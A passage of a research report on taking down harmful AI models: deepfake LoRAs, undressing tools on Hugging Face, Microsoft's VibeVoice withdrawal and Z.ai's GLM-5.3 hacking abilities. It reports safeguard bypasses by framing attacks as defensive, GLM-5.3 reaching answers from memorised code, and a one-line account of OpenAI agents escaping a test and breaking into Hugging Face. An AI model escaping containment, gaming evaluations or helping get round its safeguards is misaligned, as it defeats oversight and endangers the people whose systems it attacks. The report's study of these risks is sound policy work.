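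This definition means the researchers don't have to decide what is harmful themselves, but it covers much more than abuse. About 76% of the models they found were for sex and nudity, including content that is legal for adults in many countries, and 38% were for copying protected characters and other intellectual property. A model can belong to several categories. Only 935 models, or 4%, were for depicting real people, and 1,105 were for depicting minors in sexual contexts.

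The researchers entered 99 keywords into the hubs' search engines and collected 42,906 candidate models. GPT-5 then read each model's description, tags and samples, first to check that it generated images from text and then to classify its purpose. This left 23,947 models as of 31 May 2026. Two experts checked samples of 500 at each stage and found that GPT-5 was right about the type of model 92% of the time and about its purpose 90% of the time.

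| Hub | Harmful models found | Average downloads, where shown |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 | 1,549 |
| CivArchive | 8,318 | 23,023 |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 | 117 |
| Shakker | 1,015 | 43 |
| SeaArt | 806 | 172 |
| TensorArt | 781 | 3 |
| Hugging Face | 621 | 699 |
| ModelScope | 20 | 581 |

Wang and colleagues counted versions and copies separately, so the total is the number of listings, not distinct models. At least 9,760 listings, including everything on CivArchive, were copies that a hub had taken from elsewhere. The download figures are also hard to compare because CivArchive links to files on other sites, and it is unclear whose downloads its average represents.

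The search that found 935 models of real people would have missed the archivists' renamed copies, and Wang and colleagues call their total a lower bound. Comparing it with the 33,804 on Civitai before the ban therefore doesn't show that nearly all had disappeared.

They also tested whether the models worked as their makers advertised. They generated images with 170 of the models and with the 18 general-purpose models underlying them, and had another AI model score each image for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On requests that matched the tailored models' purpose, those models averaged 3.42 and the general-purpose ones 3.07. The gap is modest, so a user could make many kinds of harmful image fairly well without a tailored model. Likenesses of little-known people are an exception, because a general-purpose model may not have been trained on images of that person.

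### What CivArchive preserves

CivArchive began as a way to keep models available after Civitai or other hubs removed them. It stores each model's description and links to pages and files elsewhere. Of the harmful models it listed, 69% had at least one direct link to a file. The site publishes no takedown procedure, so a person who finds a model of themselves there has no stated way to get the listing removed.

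Wang and colleagues found that 997 of CivArchive's 8,318 harmful models (12%) had already disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive. This percentage does not measure how many banned models survive. To calculate that share, the researchers would have needed a list of everything Civitai had banned, including models that nobody had archived.

Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day a very large batch of its models appeared on CivArchive. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers chose to publish. But CivArchive itself copies listings from other hubs, so the batch may have been a bulk import by archivists rather than a decision by thousands of developers. Developers also kept publishing on Civitai, adding 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May.

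The archive depends heavily on Hugging Face, which its upload guidance recommends for storing files. The researchers followed links from 2,099 of the archive's listings to 3,820 files in 942 Hugging Face repositories. Only 424 accounts had uploaded those files. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files, so deleting one repository would have left all of those files available in the other.

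Most of these repositories would be almost impossible to find with an ordinary search, because 80% had no description or an empty one. The researchers found only 621 harmful models when they searched Hugging Face by keyword. Moderators at Hugging Face could find many more by following CivArchive's links. Wang and colleagues also recommend that hubs share the hashes of models they ban.

Deleting the 3,820 files would break many of CivArchive's download links until someone uploaded the files again. But some people can use the models without downloading them. The researchers matched 3,928 harmful models to the catalogue of Runware, a company that runs models on its own servers for paying customers.

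### The July 2026 investigation of hosted tools

Making a fake nude of a neighbour or classmate may not require a LoRA, because image-editing models can alter a single photograph. Hugging Face lets users run these models in a browser through "Spaces", small applications that other users have built. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, investigated these Spaces for AI Forensics, a European research group. They studied hosted tools rather than downloadable models of particular people, so their work doesn't measure what happened to the Civitai models.

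The researchers first had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the user's request or photograph. The researchers then tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces, using an AI-generated picture of a person to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine undressed the person in response to one simple request, with no attempt to get around safeguards.

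Finally, the researchers opened image-editing Spaces of their own and recorded what people asked for. They did not advertise the Spaces as sexual, and every user received an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (roughly 650) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% (about 50) targeted a minor.

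Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because a Space marketed for sexual content would attract more such requests. But the error messages may have inflated the figure, if people who wanted sexual images were more likely to keep rewording their requests. The researchers recorded nothing that would identify users, so they can't say how many people made the requests. They also can't tell how many of the photographs showed real people.

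Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable individuals, and most of the people in these photographs were apparently unknown. Civitai's ban mainly affected LoRAs of celebrities and internet personalities, so even deleting every celebrity LoRA would do little to protect people who aren't well known.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces than over downloads, because Spaces run on its own servers. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan noted that the company had reportedly admitted to a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools. The company had also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible, and Hassan asked whether it had tried. A filter for every Space might be impractical because the applications differ so much, but that is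 a weaker reason for not checking the most popular image editors.

The French children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). The Commission said it was examining the findings, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

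### How Hugging Face handles a complaint

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. When 404 Media checked in 2025, the policy did not explicitly ban models of real people. A complaint about a LoRA is therefore simple if its file name mentions pornography, and much harder if the file is called "Test model" and has no description.

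Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide says users can report a repository by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writing a description. The guide doesn't limit reports to the person depicted, so researchers and journalists can complain on a victim's behalf. But each report opens a public discussion on the repository, so a victim who files one may draw attention to the model and to herself. She can instead email the company's safety address.

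Staff do act on private reports. In no-mad's *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee tells the owner of a Space that they have flagged it for prohibited content in its gallery. The owner could still edit the Space, and the employee offered to reinstate it if the owner removed the material or added safeguards. This approach is sensible for a general-purpose tool with a badly run gallery, but less so for a LoRA whose only purpose is to make pornography of one woman, because no change would make that model acceptable.

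ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* lists several options staff have short of deletion. They can ask the uploader to change the content, lower its ranking, restrict interactions with it or label it "Not for All Audiences". They can also disable access or close the account. The label adds a warning that a visitor can dismiss with one click, and only 12% of the repositories in the Monet study's archive sample had one. A lower ranking may hide a model from people browsing Hugging Face, but it doesn't affect anyone who follows a direct link from CivArchive.

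The law gives victims more power over images than over the models that make them. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal deadline doesn't apply to LoRAs. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 goes further, with an offence that covers generators of intimate images of adults, but Transformer reported in June 2026 that this part was still awaiting implementation.

Hugging Face does not appear to have published how many deepfake models people have reported, how many it has removed or how long it took, so it is difficult to judge how well the complaints procedure works. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on their moderation at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face how many tools it had removed and what procedure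 a depicted person should follow. Moderation figures would also help outsiders interpret individual decisions, such as the company's removal in October 2026 of a model marketed for cyberattacks.

### Whether a removal succeeds

Removing a model's page may not make the file much harder to find, and even if it does, abuse may not fall. Most of the available evidence is about whether pages were removed, which anyone can check by trying a model's old address. Such checks show that Civitai carried out its ban on a large scale and that Hugging Face removed only some of the models reported to it.

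In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for deepfake pornography of European members of parliament and used the seizure of a major deepfake site to test whether traces remain after a site is taken down. More than a month after the seizure, Google still returned 47 results from the site. The links no longer opened, but they could still associate a politician's name with the pictures.

The 5,000 re-uploads and the 997 models on CivArchive show that copies exist, but researchers have not measured how long a newcomer would take to find one or how many would give up. They could take a random sample from the list of deleted models and record how many have a working copy and how many steps it takes to reach it. They could also compare each model's downloads on Civitai before the ban with those of its copies on Hugging Face. If the copies had far fewer downloads, that would suggest that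 many people had not switched to them.

None of these studies measured abuse before and after a removal. Shultz linked 138 women and nine men among 5,872 members of parliament to deepfake pornography, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. Those figures could serve as a baseline. Repeating the audit would show whether exposure was changing, but any fall would be hard to attribute to Civitai because several large deepfake sites closed around the same time. The audit also can't detect images that people make and keep to themselves.

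Without such measurements, the case for removal rests mainly on the extra effort it demands of users. Before the ban, a curious person could search Civitai for a celebrity's name and see sample pictures. Afterwards, they had to know that an archive existed, find a working copy, and obtain a compatible model and the means to run it. A committed user would do all this, and the archivists did far more, but someone acting on impulse might not. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker about uncensored language models. He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thought it unhelpful for Hugging Face to offer such models to everyone.

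This argument is convincing for celebrity LoRAs if casual users have no easier alternative. But the people who submitted photographs to AI Forensics' Spaces did not need an archive, an add-on file or a powerful computer, so some people deterred by Civitai's ban may have switched to tools like these. Deleting LoRAs will deter more people if hubs also restrict the hosted editors. Hugging Face can disable a Space for all its users at once, and anyone who copied the code to open another would need a server to run it on.

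## VibeVoice: a speech model withdrawn after misuse was found

In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew part of VibeVoice, an open-weight speech model that had been public for ten days. It gave misuse as its reason, whereas Runway described its removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the planned retirement of old research models. Three months after the withdrawal, Microsoft released a smaller speech model that does not let users supply a voice for it to imitate. Microsoft has not explained on its VibeVoice pages what the misuse was, and it still offers one of the two original models.

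### Release and withdrawal

VibeVoice turns a written script into speech. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can produce long recordings, such as podcasts and audiobooks, with up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers. The user supplies the script and a recording of each speaker's voice, and the model reads each part in the matching voice. Voice cloning, the imitation of a person's voice from a recording, was therefore part of the model's normal operation.

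Microsoft released the model on 25 August 2025, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's GitHub page. It published the weights on Hugging Face in two sizes, VibeVoice-1.5B and, a day after the first announcement, the 7B model VibeVoice-Large. The sizes are those of the Qwen2.5 language models, made by Alibaba, on which Microsoft built them. Both did well when Peng and colleagues asked 24 people to rate long conversations from six systems. The larger model came first with an average of 3.76, and the smaller one scored 3.54, ahead of a commercial model from ElevenLabs at 3.40.

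The Hugging Face user Vladiussion has preserved the larger model's original card in a copy of *VibeVoice*. In it, Microsoft limited the model to research and listed uses it did not intend or license, including impersonation without recorded consent, disinformation and live deepfakes on phone calls. It also described three safeguards:

- an audible disclaimer in every audio file, such as "This segment was generated by AI"
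- an inaudible watermark, so that other people could verify that a recording came from VibeVoice
- logs of requests, in hashed form, which Microsoft would search for patterns of abuse and summarise in quarterly statistics

Microsoft could keep such logs for the online demo it ran, but not for copies on other people's computers. It did not mention this limit in the card. It also did not explain whether the disclaimer and watermark were part of the weights or of the accompanying code, which users can edit. Peng and colleagues warn about fraud and impersonation in their report but describe none of the three safeguards.

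Microsoft also gave an email address for reports of unexpected or offensive behaviour. It promised to "update this repository with appropriate mitigations" if it received such reports or found problems itself. This commitment has a trigger and an action but no deadline. Meta's safety frameworks contain nothing as direct about open weights.

On 4 September, Microsoft deleted the larger model from Hugging Face and the whole code repository from GitHub. The best record of the date is a note written that day by someone making a backup, preserved in *VibeVoice* (2025), a page on the Python package library PyPI. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a later collection of copies, dates the removal to 5 September, but that is probably the date of Microsoft's statement. On that day Microsoft reopened the repository without the code and said it had found "instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent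 with the stated intent" and had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

### What Microsoft disclosed about the misuse

Microsoft's statement shows that the company believed it had found misuse and acted because of it. In it, Microsoft did not say how many cases there were, what they involved, whether anyone had been harmed, or which of the two models people had misused.

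Microsoft's wording covers much more than impersonation, the obvious guess. Making a commercial podcast with a research-only model, for example, is also use outside its stated intent. The model card's out-of-scope uses ranged from ransom demands to satire, and included background music and languages other than English and Chinese. Microsoft had been relaxed about some of these. On the original project page, it called the music that the model added at unexpected moments "a little easter egg we left for you". Microsoft probably did not withdraw the model because of stray music, but its statement alone does not show how serious the misuse was.

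Microsoft later used stronger language. By April 2026, the installation section of its guide *VibeVoice-TTS* contained only the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse," and a copy from September 2026 has the same line. "Widespread" suggests many more cases than "instances" did. Microsoft may have learned of more cases after the withdrawal, or it may have chosen a blunter word for the same ones. It published no figures with either statement, and the project's news list records none of the quarterly statistics the company had promised.

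How Microsoft found the misuse is also unknown. Its staff could have seen it in the online demo's logs, received a complaint by email, recognised the watermark in a recording, or read what people were posting. Knowing which would help other developers. If the evidence came from the demo, Microsoft inferred from hosted use what people might be doing with downloaded copies, as Tse and colleagues recommend. If it came from the watermark, that would be rare evidence that a watermark can help a developer find misuse of an open-weight model.

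In December 2025, the GitHub page still carried Microsoft's original promise to keep the repository disabled until out-of-scope use was impossible. By spring 2026, Microsoft had replaced the promise with the statement "we have removed the VibeVoice-TTS [text-to-speech] code from this repository". The older wording was still on Microsoft's separate project website in May 2026.

The new wording is more realistic. Microsoft could never have been confident that misuse was impossible while other people held the weights, so the original condition amounted to a permanent withdrawal. But the edit also removed the only public test of when the code might return. The news entry is still dated 5 September 2025, and someone reading it now would not learn that Microsoft had once made the withdrawal conditional.

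### What stayed available

Microsoft withdrew the code for both speech models but the weights of only the larger one. In August 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face still offered the smaller model's weight files, unchanged since the company uploaded them a year earlier. Anyone who downloaded them and didn't already have the code would have needed to find it elsewhere.

Microsoft has not explained why it withdrew the larger model but left the smaller one on its page. The larger model does imitate voices better in long recordings. Peng and colleagues measured this with software that scores how closely a generated voice matches the original. On their long conversations, the larger model scored 0.692 and the smaller one 0.548. On a separate test of short English clips, the smaller model scored 0.689, the third-best result among six systems. The tests used different recordings,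 so the scores are not directly comparable, and there is no short-clip score for the larger model. If Microsoft withdrew the larger model to prevent impersonation, the smaller one could still be used for it, since a fake voicemail needs only a short clip.

The person who wrote the PyPI note had saved the missing code about two days before the deletion, and published it on the day of the deletion along with copies of the models. AEmotion Studio traces its copy of the larger model to another Hugging Face user, aoi-ot, who also uploaded it on 4 September. Users opened discussions on Microsoft's remaining Hugging Face model page with titles such as "Where is vibevoice large ?????"

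People were building on the copies within two days. On 6 September, the maker of the PyPI backup announced that unofficial code for fine-tuning the model was coming soon. A group that maintains a copy of the original project, vibevoice-community (2025), later released such code and advertised it as a way to adapt VibeVoice to a new voice. Microsoft had listed training code among its plans before the withdrawal but never published any.

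This is good evidence of how quickly developers adopted the copies, but not of how quickly anyone misused them. Download counts on individual copies are of little help because there is no combined count for all of them. Vladiussion's copy of the larger model, for example, had three downloads in a month, but it was a duplicate of a copy by aoi-ot.

A year after the withdrawal, the larger model was probably easier to run than when Microsoft had offered it. AEmotion Studio packages the weights with the restored code and automatically compresses the model for smaller graphics cards, so it needs about 8 gigabytes of memory. Eric Bezzam contributed *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, a conversion for Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library. In *GGUF + pure-C++ runtime in CrispASR*, posted on Microsoft's own Hugging Face page, the user cstr announced another program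 that runs the smaller model with voice cloning.

Microsoft had limited legal means of stopping the redistribution of VibeVoice. It had released the model under the permissive MIT licence, which both AEmotion Studio and vibevoice-community cite as their authority to redistribute it. In 2023 Meta could claim that people were sharing LLaMA without permission, but the MIT licence gave everyone permission to share VibeVoice. Microsoft also said in the model card that it did not license the model for impersonation. That restriction is hard to reconcile with the MIT terms, and it would not forbid hosting a copy anyway. Microsoft's VibeVoice pages do not mention any takedown requests.

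Microsoft had reason to expect that people would copy VibeVoice and repost it. In 2024 its researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. VibeVoice was public for more than a week before Microsoft withdrew it, so people had more time to copy it.

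### The releases that followed

Microsoft published two more kinds of VibeVoice model after the withdrawal. The table compares them with the first two.

| Model and release date | Function | Voice cloning | What Microsoft offered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-1.5B, 25 August 2025 | Speech with up to four speakers | Yes, from the user's recordings | Weights, but no code |
| VibeVoice-Large, 26 August 2025 | The same, at higher quality | Yes, from the user's recordings | Neither |
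| VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, 3 December 2025 | Fast speech with one speaker | No, only preset voices | Weights and code |
| VibeVoice-ASR, 21 January 2026 | Turns speech into text | Not applicable | Weights, code and a fine-tuning guide |

VibeVoice-ASR has little bearing on impersonation because it transcribes speech instead of generating it. The Realtime model is a more useful comparison because it begins speaking about 300 milliseconds after receiving text, which would make it well suited to fraudulent phone calls if it could also imitate a chosen person.

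Microsoft prevented this by leaving out the component that converts a recording into an embedding, the numerical form a VibeVoice model needs to imitate a voice. The August models include that component. For the Realtime model, Microsoft made the embeddings itself and published only the results, as a fixed set of voices with names such as Emma and Carter. Microsoft says in the model's card, which Jinstudio's *VibeVoice* reproduces, that it removed the component "to avoid users creating embedding on their own".

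The omission mattered because the underlying model was good at imitation and, by one measure, would have imitated voices better than VALL-E 2, an earlier system that Microsoft had kept private. Microsoft's model card lists a voice-similarity score of 0.695 for the Realtime model on a standard English test, compared with 0.643 for VALL-E 2. The OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024) records that Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2 in July 2024 because people might use it to impersonate others.

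The restriction appears to have worked for at least some time. When vibevoice-community added the Realtime model to its project, it told users that voice cloning was unavailable "for now" because Microsoft had removed the capability. AEmotion Studio described the 25 voices available by May 2026 as the complete set. Users can ignore a written rule more easily than they can rebuild a missing component, although someone may eventually do so.

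People who wanted a different voice had to contact Microsoft's team, which could decide case by case. Microsoft did not publish the criteria. It applies a similar rule to a separate hosted product, *MAI Voice 1*, which can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio but only for customers the company has approved.

In the Realtime card, Microsoft also added a ban on disabling the watermark or interfering with other safeguards, and dropped the August card's claim about logging requests. This made the card more accurate, since people run the model privately, but Microsoft did not correct the older card. Jinstudio's copy of the 1.5B card, which already links to the Realtime model, still contains the claim.

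In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face showed about 649,000 downloads for the restricted Realtime model and 35,100 for the 1.5B model. This gap does not show that people who wanted to clone voices had given up. Realtime may have been downloaded more because it is smaller and Microsoft supplies the code to run it. People who wanted cloning could also have obtained the 1.5B model from copies that the official counter leaves out.

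### Whether misuse changed the later release

Microsoft documented most of the steps from VibeVoice's first release to a changed later model. It announced the release, and later said it had withdrawn the model because it had found misuse. Outsiders could confirm the withdrawal because the files disappeared, but their only evidence of the misuse is Microsoft's statement. They can also confirm that the later Realtime model lacks the component for adding new voices, which Microsoft said it left out for safety.

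Microsoft did not say that the misuse it found in September led to the restriction it introduced in December. It came closest on its GitHub page that month, where it wrote that it was supplying the voices in fixed form "to mitigate deepfake risks and ensure low latency for the first speech chunk". The September statement about misuse appeared just below, so a reader would naturally connect the two.

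Other explanations are possible. Microsoft had been worried about impersonation since at least VALL-E 2, so it might have restricted a fast speech model regardless of what happened in September. The fixed voices also made the model respond sooner, which is the second reason Microsoft gave for them. The small model was not itself a response to misuse. Microsoft had listed a 0.5B streaming version as "on the way" in August, so its size and speed were probably planned from the beginning.

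The misuse still probably influenced the restriction. Microsoft already knew about VALL-E 2 when, in August, it released two models that could clone any voice from a recording. After it found misuse, it released no further speech generator with that ability, and it removed a component instead of relying again on a disclaimer, a watermark and a list of forbidden uses. The case for a causal link would be very strong if an early plan for the streaming model showed that Microsoft had intended in August to let users supply their own voices.

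Microsoft found misuse of VibeVoice and then released a more restricted model, although it had not said in advance that misuse could change its next release. OpenAI had said this about GPT-2, but it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

The restriction covers only the Realtime model, so anyone who wants to clone a voice can still use the older models, much as offenders kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5. But Microsoft controls the official page for VibeVoice-1.5B and could take it down, while Stability AI did not control the official page for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

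## GLM-5.3: delayed weights and a removed cyberattack version

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced its language model GLM-5.3 but kept the weights private for about two weeks because its tests had shown that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Microsoft, by contrast, withdrew VibeVoice after people misused it. After Z.ai released the weights, other people uploaded uncensored derivatives to Hugging Face. In early October, Hugging Face removed one that its maker advertised for cyberattacks but left up others from the same account.

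### The two-week delay

Z.ai planned to spend the two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Meanwhile, the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

It is less clear who else could use the model during those weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists Z.ai's API and coding subscription among the ways to use it from launch. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives subscription prices starting at $18 a month. But Tse and colleagues, in the framework Z.ai co-wrote, describe the partners getting access first, followed by API users. Both accounts could be true if the partners started before the announcement. If anyone could subscribe on 14 August, the delay stopped people from running private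 copies but not from using the model, and Z.ai was relying on its control of the servers to limit misuse.

Z.ai set the release date before it had finished testing. Its launch post, as quoted by SemiAnalysis, promised the weights "in two weeks". The partners' findings could still have led Z.ai to train the model to refuse more requests, but accounts of the launch mention no result that would have made the company keep the weights private. OpenAI was more explicit in 2019, when it said misuse of a smaller GPT-2 or a partner's findings could change its plan to release the largest version.

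Z.ai published the weights roughly on schedule. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI site, gives the date as 28 August, while *GLM-5.3* by noze, an Italian technology company, gives 25 August.

### What Z.ai's tests showed

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Two measure how well a model can write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack software. The card compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model from OpenAI.

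| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Develop exploits for real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Complete exploitation tasks (869 in total) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and well behind at exploiting them, but it improved on GLM-5.2 much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The gains in exploitation are more worrying because a working exploit is most useful to an attacker, whereas a list of flaws is useful to anyone who wants to fix them.

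Z.ai wrote in the card that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", but Axios reports that the company had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. These accounts could both be true if, as DeepLearning.AI's article suggests, Z.ai wanted a model that was better at finding flaws and was surprised by how much better it also became at exploiting them.

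The scores should be read with some care. As noze points out, Z.ai adjusted ExploitGym's six-hour limit for how fast each model produces text, so it does not equal six hours of clock time. Z.ai also did not run GPT-5.6 Sol on that test itself. The CyberGym score may partly reflect memorization, since the flaws in that test were already known. When the security firm Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on open-source code with deliberately added flaws, code memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, and that cutting off internet access does not prevent it.

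Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June under the MIT licence, so a well-funded group could have tried to train it for hacking in a similar way without waiting for Z.ai. This would have been difficult, because Z.ai needed so many practice environments that it used AI agents to build them. But the possibility is a reason for developers to test what further training could add to an open-weight model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

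### Whether misuse of GLM-5.2 played a part

Z.ai could also have been cautious because hackers were already interested in GLM-5.2. Nine days after that model's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on discussions of it in online forums. Some people had found they could get past its safeguards just by presenting an attack as defensive work. The model also gave hackers an alternative to buying purpose-built criminal models or stolen access to hosted ones.

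In July the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". It found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model that Anthropic had released four months earlier.

Z.ai said it delayed the weights because of what GLM-5.3 could do. Its staff may well have read both reports, but neither the model card nor Tse and colleagues' account of the staged release mentions misuse of an earlier GLM model. The forum posts were also evidence of interest rather than of completed attacks. On the public record, Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.3 prompted the delay, and there is no evidence that misuse of GLM-5.2 did.

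The delay also benefited Z.ai commercially, which probably made it easier to accept but wasn't the main reason for it. While the weights were private, no other company could host the model and undercut Z.ai's prices. A warning that a model is dangerously capable is also good advertising, as critics of OpenAI had suggested about GPT-2. But Z.ai had only two weeks to profit from being the only seller, and during that time it gave away a smaller model that competed with its own service.

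### GLM-5.3-Flash

The smaller model was GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 321 billion parameters to GLM-5.3's 753 billion. People had been using it without knowing who had made it, under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Z.ai then confirmed that it had made the model and immediately released the weights. DeepLearning.AI's article reports this and describes GLM-5.3's weights as still to come.

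Z.ai had therefore tried out both models through hosted access, but it presented this period as a safety measure only for the larger one. Flash may have been much weaker at hacking, which would have made its immediate release reasonable. Readers can't check this from the larger model's card, which contains no scores for Flash.

Flash, which had no announced delay, also seems to have been more popular. By 2 September, noze counted 441,348 downloads of Flash on Hugging Face and 94,403 of GLM-5.3. The full model is much harder to run. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has, though a criminal group could rent a large enough server.

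### Finding flaws before attackers do

When Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights. But it could help software makers fix flaws in their products first, which protects people no matter whose copy of a model an attacker uses.

Before the launch, Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws in real software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Z.ai's collaborators as researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including Windows, macOS and Android. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of them were medium to high severity. The flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years, and the oldest dated from 1981.

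These results are stronger evidence of the model's ability than its CyberGym score. In Irregular's test, the model could compare altered code with the original it remembered, but such a comparison would not reveal a flaw that had been in the original for decades.

Outsiders could check only a few of the findings at first. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws in its public ledger and was withholding details of the other 2,383, according to baeke.info (2026). Withholding details is normal because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But researchers commonly give software makers around 90 days to fix a flaw, and Z.ai published the weights after about two weeks. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the same model on the same software and perhaps find some of the same flaws before the makers had fixed them.

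On the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for their maintainers. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the company released a scanning service called OpenVuln. The offer suits the many volunteers who maintain widely used software but cannot afford a security audit. However, maintainers have to ask for a scan, work through the results and write the fixes, and their users then have to install the new versions. The offer does not help companies whose code is private, although they can run the weights on their own servers.

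In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Safeguards stopped American models from helping Hugging Face investigate, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). The case supports Z.ai's argument that defenders need capable open-weight models, but it doesn't show that these models help defenders more than attackers.

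Anthropic gave defenders much longer by restricting Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group from April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Such a head start over attackers lasts only until another developer publishes a comparable model, which the paper says Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

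### How well the safeguards held

Z.ai's model card does not include the results of its two weeks of safety testing. It contains detailed notes on how Z.ai ran the benchmarks but no refusal rate for harmful requests. Outside tests of the released model suggest that whatever Z.ai did to strengthen it had limited effect.

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards. When they had it attack known flaws in web browsers, it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By this measure, GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was almost as good as a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

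Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells hosted access, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Irregular's results also support it. Pogorelec reports that Irregular asked the officially released model to carry out 13 multistage attacks in simulated networks. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The lack of refusals is a little less concerning than it seems, because a model may reasonably help with an attack that looks like an authorised test.

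None of these tests shows whether the delay made the model safer. That would require comparing the version Z.ai had on 14 August with the one it released. Better refusals would have mattered mainly for people who use the model unmodified or through a hosting company. When Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests, according to Stokel-Walker.

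OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's article called the alarm excessive, citing a test of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, by the American and British AI safety institutes. Kimi K3 never managed the most severe kind of attack in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models managed it in 20 on average with their safeguards off. These results are less reassuring about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

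Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 and thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of observed misuse is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence because the weights had been public for only about six weeks and, as with GPT-2, attackers can run private copies.

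### The licence's security review

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and wrote a new one for GLM-5.3. According to noze, the new licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds one condition. A company needs to pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if it meets two tests:

- It lets other people run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data.
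- It and its affiliates have had revenue of more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months.

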